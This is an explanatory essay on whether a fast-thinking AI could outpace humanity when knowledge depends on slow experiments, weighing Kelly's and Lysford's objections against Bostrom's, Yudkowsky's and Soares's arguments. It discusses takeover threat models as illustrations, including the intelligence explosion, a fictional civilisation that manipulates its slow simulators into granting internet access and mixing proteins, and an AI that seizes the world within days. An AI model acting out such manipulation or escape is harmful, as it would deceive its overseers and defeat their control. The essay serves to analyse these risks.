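# Can a fast-thinking AI outpace humanity if knowledge has to come from experiment?

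## What is the fast-thinker argument, and what is the objection from experiment?

The fast-thinker argument is that a machine able to think much faster and better than people would soon outpace them in science, technology and power. Versions of it have circulated since the 1960s, ranging from the bold claim that thought can replace most experiments to the modest one that a fast thinker would outpace people wherever feedback is digital. The main objection is that much knowledge comes only from measuring things, building them and watching them fail. A test on a living cell, for example, takes the same time however fast the experimenter thinks.

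### The intelligence explosion

The fast-thinker argument usually starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make. Good's condition, quoted by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine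 within the twentieth century.

The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine more intelligent than any human will be better than any human at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same holds for each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

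Current writers define an intelligence explosion by its pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of this feedback loop already runs inside AI companies, which report that AI speeds up their own research. Those reports don't establish whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

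Chalmers distinguishes Good's idea from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines as able as human engineers take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so speed would pass every finite limit within that time. As Chalmers notes, physics rules out infinite speed, though it probably allows speeds far above human speed.

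The sum also depends on every part of each cycle getting shorter. If every new design needs three months in a factory, however fast the designer works, the first three doublings arrive after 27, 42 and 51 months, and no two doublings are ever less than three months apart. A fixed delay like this rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but progress can still be very fast, since a doubling every three months is a sixteenfold gain each year. Much of the dispute over experiments is about how long such delays are and how many there are.

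### Speed and quality of thought

Speed of thought is how many steps of reasoning a thinker completes in an hour. Quality of thought is how good its conclusions are for a given amount of evidence and effort. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares improving intelligence to improving as a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. Bostrom likewise distinguishes speed superintelligence, collective superintelligence (many smaller minds working together), and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

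Thinking faster does not automatically improve the quality of thought. Vinge called speed alone "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Chalmers also treats speed and quality as independent, so he does not count a machine as more intelligent if it is only faster.

The difference between faster and better thinking matters when knowledge depends on experiments. Faster thinking shortens the time between experiments but not the experiments themselves. Vinge imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than its keepers. To that mind, a cell culture that needs one day would seem to take about 2,700 years. Better thinking might help more, because a better thinker may need fewer experiments if it chooses more informative ones or learns more from each.

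Vinge also gave a reason to expect that thought could replace trial and error. Natural selection tests every variation in the real world, which takes whole lifetimes. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, and Vinge estimated that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than people would be ahead of them by a comparable margin. The argument assumes that the simulation is a good enough copy of the world, and the objection from experiment begins with doubts about that assumption.

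### Kelly and Lysford: calendar time and experimental time

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2008) coined the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems that in fact need experiments. He was responding to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it has a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

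Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that no intelligence could discover how a cell ages just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature does not contain enough of the right data. Getting the data takes what he calls calendar time, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace and experiments on living things take days at best, and often months or years. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that an AI could not produce working fusion in a day by thinking over the record of past nuclear experiments.

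In a 2017 essay, Kelly responded at more length to the obvious reply that a fast machine could simulate the cell. He argued that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and someone has to check it against the real thing, at the real thing's pace, to find out whether the missing part mattered. A complete simulation of a human body, including every molecule of every cell, would run slower than the body. Kelly accepts that rough models are useful for picking out promising paths. He also applied this objection to Good's loop. Inventing a new kind of mind takes experiments, data and trial and error as well as intelligence, so AI that builds AI would also have to wait for results.

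Kelly concedes more than his tone suggests. He has no doubt that a very capable AI would speed up science, partly by asking questions no human would ask, but he denies that great discoveries would arrive within the first minute, day or even year. He does not estimate the speed-up, and his examples are not enough to estimate it, because they show that some experiments are unavoidable but not how many. In 2017 he acknowledged that he could be wrong and that some kind of AI singularity was possible, though he thought it highly unlikely.

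Kelly's thinker knows which experiment to run, but Collin Lysford's *Desystemize #5* (2021) considers a thinker that does not yet know what to measure. The essay builds on a paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about common fallacies in AI, and uses the board game Go as one example. Every point on a Go board is empty or holds a black or white stone, so a program can record the whole position. A friend's mood has no such list of possible states. To judge it, one has to work out what matters tonight, for example that the friend is looking forward to a concert, feels out of shape, and is waiting for news of a mother's recovery from surgery.

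Lysford considers deciding which details to turn into data a part of intelligence. When a system learns from a ready-made dataset, other people have already made those decisions, and the system can be only as smart as their choices allow. Lysford applies this to the fear that an AI able to reprogram itself might go through millions of improvements over one weekend. Those rounds would improve how the machine processes its records, but it would still need real experiments to find out whether the records hold the right facts. Lysford contrasts these with machine-learning experiments, in which researchers slice the same static dataset in different ways, and concludes that a mind becomes more intelligent "in experimental time, not computer time".

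Lysford does not rule out a superintelligent AI, only one that arrives over a weekend. The argument is strongest where nobody yet knows which facts matter, and it barely applies to problems like Go, where all the relevant information is available from the start. The essay leaves open how much of science, or of AI research, resembles Go.

### What "messy detail" covers

Both objections assume that the world holds more relevant detail than any description of it. John Salvatier (2017), in *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*, illustrates this with basement stairs. On paper, the stairs are two long parallel boards, some shorter boards to step on, and metal brackets to hold them. In practice, the long boards need an angled cut at each end, and there is no obvious way to mark the angle. The boards are not straight, because the sawmill cut them wet and they warped as they dried. The screws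 go in slightly crooked and pull the brackets off their pencil lines. The builder can drill guide holes first, but by now has to move each bracket an inch, because a screw driven into an old hole follows the old path. Screws longer than two inches come through the top of the step and can injure someone's foot.

Salvatier once argued with his father over how to mark the angled cuts for another staircase. Salvatier wanted to get his trigonometry textbook and calculate the angle, but his father wanted to hold the board in place and trace it. Salvatier later decided that his father had been right about the calculating, because it assumes the board is straight, which tracing does not. Doing the calculation faster would still have given the wrong cut.

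The stairs story is one family's anecdote, and stairs are not a research frontier. Salvatier's larger claim is that important details are invisible until someone notices them, and look like noise until then. Early makers of thermometers often filled them with brandy or other spirits, and natural philosophers considered alcohol as a standard fluid. It took careful work by the Swiss physicist Jean-André De Luc in the eighteenth century to show that alcohol thermometers are highly nonlinear and that their readings vary with the strength of the spirit. This is a real example of something close to Lysford's point about records.

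"Messy detail" runs together three obstacles that call for different remedies, and the stairs contain all of them.

Some experiments are slow no matter how fast the experimenter thinks. For example, you can't see how a wet board will warp until it dries. An experiment's test time is how long it needs to give a result. Kelly's examples, experiments on cells and in colliders, have long test times.

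Local knowledge is knowledge about one particular place, machine, organisation or person. For example, the bend in this board isn't in any textbook and can't be worked out from a theory of wood, but anyone in the room can see it in a second. Local knowledge can be very quick to get, but somebody or something has to be there to look.

Some know-how has never been written down. An experienced carpenter can start a screw so that it goes in straight, but may be unable to explain how. This is tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In a comment under a copy of *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*, a programmer who had taken up furniture-making wrote that with wood and buildings, theory is often worth a tiny fraction of tacit knowledge. A machine that learns from text will not find such knowledge there, though it might pick it up through practice or by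 watching.

An argument that addresses one of these may not address the others. For example, cameras and sensors everywhere would supply many local facts but would not make cells divide faster.

### Why the answer matters

The question matters first because it affects how much warning people would get. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that Bostrom calls the rise of AI to superintelligence "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years. If progress needs only thinking, a fast rise, which would leave almost no time to respond, is at least conceivable. If progress depends on work in laboratories and factories, people would have more time and would see more of it happening along the way.

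Kelly told his readers that they could relax, and Lysford told worried ones that they could sleep easy. One reader of Lysford was unconvinced, pointing out that air travel speeds up the spread of viruses and social media speeds up the spread of memes, and that both make it harder to cope even though neither is infinitely fast. Chan and colleagues add that slow steps may hold back defence more than attack. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one recipient after another.

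Power is also at stake. A three-month head start matters little if the next weapon needs five years of trials, but it could be decisive if a machine can do years of work in that time. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first. They also partly agree with Kelly, saying that even AI systems that surpass people across the board may not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialised materials take time.

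## What is the strongest form of the argument?

Kelly's target was a machine that reads everything, thinks for a few hours and comes out with a plan for molecular factories. The fast-thinker argument doesn't need anything so quick. Put as carefully as its defenders put it, it has five premises:

1. Machines can run far faster than the neurons in a human brain.
2. Once one capable machine exists, making thousands of copies is cheap.
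3. Machines can think better than people, not only faster.
4. Machines that think faster and better can build successors that are faster and better still.
5. A large enough lead in thought becomes a lead in science, technology and power.

The last premise is the most vulnerable to the need for experiment. Someone could accept the other four and still think a million brilliant machines would have to wait for a cell culture to grow.

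### Speed, copies and quality

The argument that a fast-thinking AI could outpace humanity starts with hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's comparison of neurons and computer chips. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern chip runs through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while optical signals between processors can travel at the speed of light.

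A single thought may take many chip cycles, so an AI's speed advantage depends on how many it needs. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* estimates about a thousand or fewer on hardware modelled on the brain, which gives a millionfold speed-up. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes assumptions much more generous to the brain and still concludes that 2025 hardware could run digital minds overwhelmingly faster than biological ones. These are estimates of what is possible, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) allows that the first advanced AI might think slowly even while using a large share of the world's computers.

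Speed matters because many discoveries have to come in order. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky uses the term "serial causal depth" for the number of events that can happen one after another, each depending on the last. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor performs about a hundred trillion steps in a day. Those steps are much simpler than remarks, but neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row.

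Copying adds numbers. A human expert takes decades to train and cannot hand the training on, but a program's copies start with everything the original knows. In Bostrom's example, a billion copies could pool their memories every hour, so that each knew what all the others had just learned. Yudkowsky illustrates the human handicap with a 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov and "The World", a team of over fifty thousand people who chose their moves by vote. The team played far better than its strongest members would have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months. Had the team been able to copy its best player's skill into everyone else, it might have done better. (Kasparov was also reading the team's online discussion, which, as Yudkowsky admits, weakens the example.)

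Adding workers does not help much when each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky points out that Intel had not doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, presumably because the next discoveries depended on the current ones. An AI would therefore gain most from extra copies on work that divides into independent parts, and from faster thinking on work that has to be done in order.

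The premise about quality is the hardest to define precisely and probably the most important. In an essay for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom wrote that better mental architecture and ways of learning might matter more than processing power. People can hold only four or five items in working memory at once, and they have specialised brain machinery for vision but none for engineering or programming. A machine could have a far larger working memory and dedicated machinery for engineering. Quality can make up for a large gap in speed. At chess, Kasparov considered a couple of moves a second and could still compete with IBM's Deep Blue, which examined vastly more.

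One objection is that the biggest gains in quality of thought have already happened. Perhaps humans surpassed chimpanzees by crossing a single threshold, to language and abstract thought, and there is nothing comparable beyond it. Yudkowsky accepts that there are thresholds but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important ones. Many people try and fail to understand linear algebra, and he sees no reason why the limit on what can be understood should be exactly at the level of the most capable humans. This is a reasonable argument for some room above the human level, but it doesn't settle how much room there is or how far it would reduce the need for experiments.

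### Machines that improve their successors

Bostrom models the fourth premise with a simple ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, a later instalment of the reading guide to his book, gives the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. If a smarter system supplies more of the effort, growth speeds up, as long as the difficulty doesn't rise just as fast. Bostrom thinks the difficulty probably won't rise that fast, and concludes that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would likely take between minutes and years.

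The guide reconstructs his reasoning in ten steps but does not accept it. It considers the most controversial step to be the one that gets AI to "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It uses Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, employees who spent 0.5% of their working hours searching would save only 0.05% of their time. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to build up. AI systems that write code and run research feed back into their own development much more directly than a search engine does, so the example looks less persuasive now than it did in 2014.

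The time each round takes matters as much as the size of the gain. Yudkowsky explains this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slow decay of fission products. The reaction would have died out without them, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same growth per generation, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but it illustrates how a small but necessary share of slow experimental results could set the pace of an intelligence explosion.

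In the speed explosion, the best-known mathematical version of the loop, no step lags behind the others, and speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. The idea goes back to Solomonoff, but the series of halving intervals comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes. Yudkowsky no longer relies on it. By 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter much more than faster chips, partly because chip factories take so long to build.

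The model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is different and more careful. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with today's human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff assumes that

- d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*, so the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper; and
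- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*, so computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows.

He sets *A* at about 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays at its original size. If the community is twice as large, the doubling time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive rate of spending. If *R* is 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices, this takes about four and a half years. At a tenth of that spending, it takes about eleven years.

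Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the eleven years. He said the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, and noted that they had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits.

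The second equation also assumes that costs start to fall twice as fast the moment the community doubles, with no delay for building a factory or finding out whether a new kind of transistor works. If each round includes any fixed delay, the infinity disappears. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves this more generally. Solomonoff also ignores these delays when he describes the result. He imagines a century of advances arriving in one year, and lists relativity and quantum mechanics alongside aeroplanes, large rockets and fusion bombs. More thinkers might well have produced relativity sooner, but people had to build and test rockets to find out which designs failed.

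### A mind a million times faster

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's main example of a speed superintelligence, a computer emulation of a human brain. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

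A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human one lives through a subjective year in about 32 seconds.

| Time in the outside world | Felt at 10,000 times human speed | Felt at 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 1.1 years | 114 years |
| 8-hour working day | 9 years | 913 years |
| 1 day | 27 years | 2,700 years |
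| 1 year | 10,000 years | 1 million years |

Both sides can use the row for a single day, which gives the machine 2,700 years. A believer would say that before a one-day laboratory test finishes, the machine can work through every result the test might give and plan what to do after each. A sceptic would reply that the test still takes a day, so the machine spends those 2,700 years waiting for the result. Yudkowsky jokes about this in a footnote, where an AI that has taken over the world in four days complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins to arrive.

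Whether a fast-thinking AI can outpace humanity depends on how many tests have to be done one after another, because thinking faster doesn't speed up events in the outside world. If a new technology needs ten one-day tests in a row, the wait is ten days, which people would find astonishingly fast. With 3,650 such tests, the wait is ten years, however much thinking the AI does between them.

Bostrom recognized that physical events would seem slow to a fast mind. He writes that to a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. (A fall from table height lasts about 0.4 seconds, so a little over an hour is more accurate.) He expected such a mind to prefer digital work, where things happen at roughly its own pace. *Superintelligence 5* adds that it might also cope by being very small.

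Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives physical reasons for that preference. By his estimate, computers could switch about a hundred thousand times faster before reaching the hard limits for ordinary matter, which leaves plenty of room for the premise about speed. But physical action is much slower. If a robot arm takes a tenth of a second to respond, a two-gigahertz chip runs 200 million cycles in that time. A sensor that takes readings more often also catches less light or sound in each one, until noise hides the signal. Being tiny would help because small devices respond faster than large ones. Sandberg also warns that fast decisions may be worse if they rest on too little data.

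### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to Kelly

In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that fields varied a great deal in how long researchers had to wait for experiments and observations. Particle physicists need accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for telescope time, whereas mathematicians need only to think. He proposed a rough test for the fields in between. Most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are the bottleneck and not the equipment. This test overstates how much faster thinking would help, because some experiments, such as cell cultures and drug trials, continue overnight.

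He also argued that today's instruments are slow partly because nobody has had much reason to speed them up. Faster equipment is worth little while human thought is the limit, but once thought is plentiful, investment will flow to whatever is still slow. Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that sensors and machines take much longer to build than algorithms take to rewrite, so they could act like the late neutrons in the reactor. He answered that thought alone might open a shortcut. If a machine could predict how proteins fold, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting single proteins' shapes in 2020, and no such nanotechnology has appeared. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining a superintelligence using the tool, but the nanotechnology evidently requires more than predicting those shapes.

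The best modern version of the reply is *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It. It begins by conceding Kelly's main point that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. For example, if a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes. The hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

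Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fast thinker would try to reduce the time it spent waiting for experiments. They imagine a civilisation full of copies of people like Marie Curie and John von Neumann, running at ten thousand times human speed. It would see very early that it was mostly waiting for results, and would use its enormous spare capacity for thought to shorten the wait, whether by getting more from existing data, designing more informative tests or building faster equipment. Kelly's examples leave out this possibility because they take the experiments as given.

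When tests are expensive, people already plan more carefully and try to learn more from each one. Software engineers release things that don't quite work and fix them afterwards, because trying again costs almost nothing. Engineers who build space probes can't do that, so they spend far longer on the design and pack in as many instruments as they can. This supports the idea that thought can replace some trials, but probe builders also test their hardware heavily on the ground and rely on physics established by earlier experiments.

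Yudkowsky and Soares's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was planned to take fifteen years and cost three billion dollars. It finished two years early and 300 million dollars under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and machines. They did find a bottleneck and widen it, but it took them about eleven years to reach the fast part, during which they had to develop those methods and machines and get them working.

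Removing a bottleneck can take experiments too. One suggested shortcut is a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that an AI would not have to wait for human technicians. Engineering it would mean growing and testing many bacteria that didn't work, and that could go no faster than bacteria grow. The reply makes a convincing case that a fast thinker would need fewer and quicker tests than people do, but it doesn't estimate how many fewer, and Kelly didn't estimate how many are unavoidable.

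### The strong, middle and weak versions

People who accept all five premises can still mean quite different things by the last one.

In its strongest form, the argument is that thought can replace most experiments, because the data people have already collected contain most of the answers and a good enough mind could infer them. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is the best-known illustration. The argument depends heavily on the premise that the AI reasons better than people, since a mind that only reasoned faster would make the same mistakes sooner. It fails if existing data often fit several theories equally well, because then only a new observation can decide between them.

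In the middle version of the argument, experiments are still necessary, but a better thinker needs so few of them that it makes progress far faster than we do. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend this version in their reply to Kelly. A machine that could find a new drug with fifty well-chosen experiments instead of five thousand would be far ahead of any human laboratory, even if each experiment took just as long. This version is much weaker if the remaining tests are long and have to run in sequence, or if finding out what to test takes years of on-site work.

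The weak version of the argument is that a fast-thinking AI would outpace people wherever feedback is digital, and that this would be enough to matter. A mathematician can check a proof and a programmer can run a program without waiting for a physical experiment. This version is consistent with nearly everything Kelly wrote about cells and colliders, and its first claim requires little more than an AI that thinks fast and can be copied. The second claim is harder to establish, because an AI could be far ahead of people in software and mathematics and still depend on them for all its laboratory and factory work.

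## How much can be worked out from data already in hand?

The strong version of the fast-thinker argument, that thought can replace most experiments, depends on how much people have overlooked in the data they already have. They have certainly overlooked some things. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a model of the heavens with about thirty bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nothing as intricate followed for some 1,400 years. A cleverer civilisation might have made both advances much sooner. But these cases show that people were slow to try things, not that they could have done without experiments, since a balloon-maker still has to find out which cloth holds hot air.

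### Yudkowsky's alien message

Yudkowsky makes the case for the strong version in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that the changes reach Earth one second apart. People read the changes as binary digits. After about seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits, the changes stop. The digits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, and physicists come to suspect it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more grids arrive at ten-year intervals. By the third, the physicists have a good theory of how objects move in the other universe, and the fourth grid adds little.

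The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who are probably running our universe as a simulation. Humanity works out their psychology, talks them into giving it internet access and reads a few of their physics papers. It then tricks one of them into mixing vials of made-to-order proteins, which assemble themselves into tiny machines. This takes half a billion years of human time, or three days of the senders' time, counting from when they start talking to us.

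Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information his senses gave him. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis within three frames, though it might consider Newton's theory more likely.

Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data limits what can be worked out. On average, one more binary digit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty perfectly informative digits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a single photograph contains millions of digits. But digits add nothing if they repeat earlier ones or have no connection with the question. He argues that this limit is still far above anything people achieve.

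The plot also gives sceptics some support. After years of study, a whole civilisation of brilliant people has two leading theories of the first grid. One is the five-dimensional picture, and the other treats the grid as a cellular automaton, a pattern in which each cell changes according to fixed rules. The first 128 digits of the second grid are enough to decide between them, and the third grid then forces a major change to the winning theory. Thinking harder about the first grid had stopped helping, and everyone had to wait for more data.

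### What three frames of video contain

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal tested the apple claim in detail. A mathematician can write down any number of possible laws of gravity without any data, so titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would give the machine real grounds for taking general relativity seriously. The test generously assumes that the machine can decode the image files and do any mathematics, however hard.

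The first frame rules out a huge range of possible worlds. If the apple has turned a little by the second frame, red patches near its centre have shifted further than patches near its rim, and some have disappeared round one side while others have appeared on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions would produce that pattern. With a third frame, the machine can detect that the apple is speeding up. Later frames of the same fall add little new information.

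Gravity is harder. Two apples dropped side by side attract each other, as Newton's theory says all masses do, but so weakly that they appear to fall straight down, which looks like evidence against the theory. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) Over three frames of ordinary video, the movement is less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, and a gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder than their attraction does. Henry Cavendish detected this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of nearly 160 kilograms, a delicate twisting balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

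The frames also fit simpler explanations than Newton's. Perhaps everything accelerates downwards at the same rate, or perhaps someone filmed the apple inside a rocket with its engine on. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the machine has to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies out of shot, with its centre thousands of kilometres away. Even then, it can't tell whether the attraction weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all. Near the ground, gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million per metre of height, which no webcam could measure. Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by even less in this setting, so the frames give no reason to prefer it.

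Yudkowsky suggested that the machine might guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. But how far a blade bends depends on its weight and stiffness, and neither is visible. titotal then revealed that the apple and the grass in the post's two pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently inferred general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

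One good reply from readers of the post was that simplicity depends on what the thinker already knows. Einstein's equations fit on one line for someone who knows the geometry of curved space, and a mind that had spent ages exploring that geometry might find them as natural as Newton's. titotal conceded that general relativity is a natural step for someone who knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but the viewer of three frames doesn't have that knowledge.

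Another reader thought the light would be more informative than the fall. A real photograph contains shadows, colours and perhaps water drops that bend light, and the reader thought someone who understood light well enough could work out relativity from these. titotal answered that a webcam doesn't record a spectrum. For each point in the image, it stores three numbers, which measure the light that came through a red, a green and a blue filter. A spectrograph would help a great deal, but using one means making a different measurement.

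In a third reply, a reader guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images can hold megabytes, so the images might contain more than enough data to pick out the right laws. However, a hypothesis that explains the pixels has to describe the planet, the apple and the camera as well as the laws, which takes far more space than the laws alone. A shorter description with the wrong laws could easily be chosen instead.

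Even if the right hypothesis is the shortest, the machine has to find it. Someone has written a ray tracer, a program that works out how light makes a picture, in 64 bytes. If every atom in the universe tested one program every nanosecond for a hundred billion years, they would get through the programs of up to about 44 bytes, and so would not reach the ray tracer. No physical thinker can search this way, so the machine needs hunches from experience about where to look.

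People can infer more from a small amount of data when they have relevant experience. *Think Twice* describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of six by seven pixels. The portrait held only about 168 bits, but the participants had spent their lives looking at faces and had seen Napoleon's before. A real AI would likewise start with prior knowledge, from the scientific literature, and titotal agrees that it would have far more data than the machine in the test. One of the people arguing with titotal didn't defend the three-frame claim and considered it irrelevant to anything that mattered. The apple example is good evidence that a few pictures cannot establish a theory of gravity, but it is weak evidence about what a machine could infer from everything people have ever measured.

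### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

Einstein's own work is a better test, because he did find general relativity with very little new data. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. (titotal gives 38, the figure the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier published in 1859.) In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated this extra movement from an early version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. The finished version of 1915 gave 43. Einstein could see that the new theory was better than the old one without waiting for new observations.

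*If Anyone Builds It* concludes that the 1919 eclipse test did not delay any real progress. British astronomers photographed stars close to the Sun during the eclipse and found that their light bent as Einstein had predicted. Many scientists had given little weight to Mercury's orbit, which his theory also explained, because the observations were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares consider discounting older evidence a crutch for people prone to hindsight and to bending theories to fit known facts. In their view, a careful reasoner could give that evidence its full weight.

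They count the wait for the eclipse test as eight years, starting from 1911, when Einstein had only an incomplete theory that predicted half the correct bending of light. He corrected the figure in 1915 by improving the theory, with no new measurement of starlight. This was a success for thought, and a faster thinker might have reached the right answer within days of the wrong one.

But Einstein used other people's measurements. Le Verrier's figure came from records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1697 and 1848. The idea that light has the same speed for every observer grew out of a century of experiments on electricity, magnetism and light. The theory also relies on heavy and light objects falling at the same rate, which the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had checked to about one part in twenty million by 1890. A machine could have shortened the decade or so that Einstein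 spent on the theory, but the observations of Mercury had taken a century and a half.

Le Verrier's career also shows that good reasoning from existing data can go wrong. In 1846 he explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. He then explained oddities in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a small planet near the Sun, which people named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it wasn't there. Nobody could know that this second inference was wrong without looking for the planet or having a better theory.

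### Proteins and hurricanes

Protein folding is the closest modern test of the strong version. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In both the 1990s scenario that Kelly quoted and *That Alien Message*, solving protein folding leads to self-assembling machines within days.

Sceptics had serious reasons to doubt even the first step, but they were wrong to think the problem was too big to compute. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who listed some kinds of protein folding among problems that get exponentially harder as they get bigger, so that even an enormous increase in computing power helps little. AlphaFold avoided this difficulty by learning from examples to predict the finished shape directly from the chain, without simulating the folding atom by atom.

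The examples, however, came from laboratories. AlphaFold trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures from a public archive that opened in 1971. To add one, researchers typically had to purify a protein, get it to form crystals and X-ray them, which could take years. AlphaFold also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. If two links in the protein chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded shape. Those comparisons use the results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error by natural selection.

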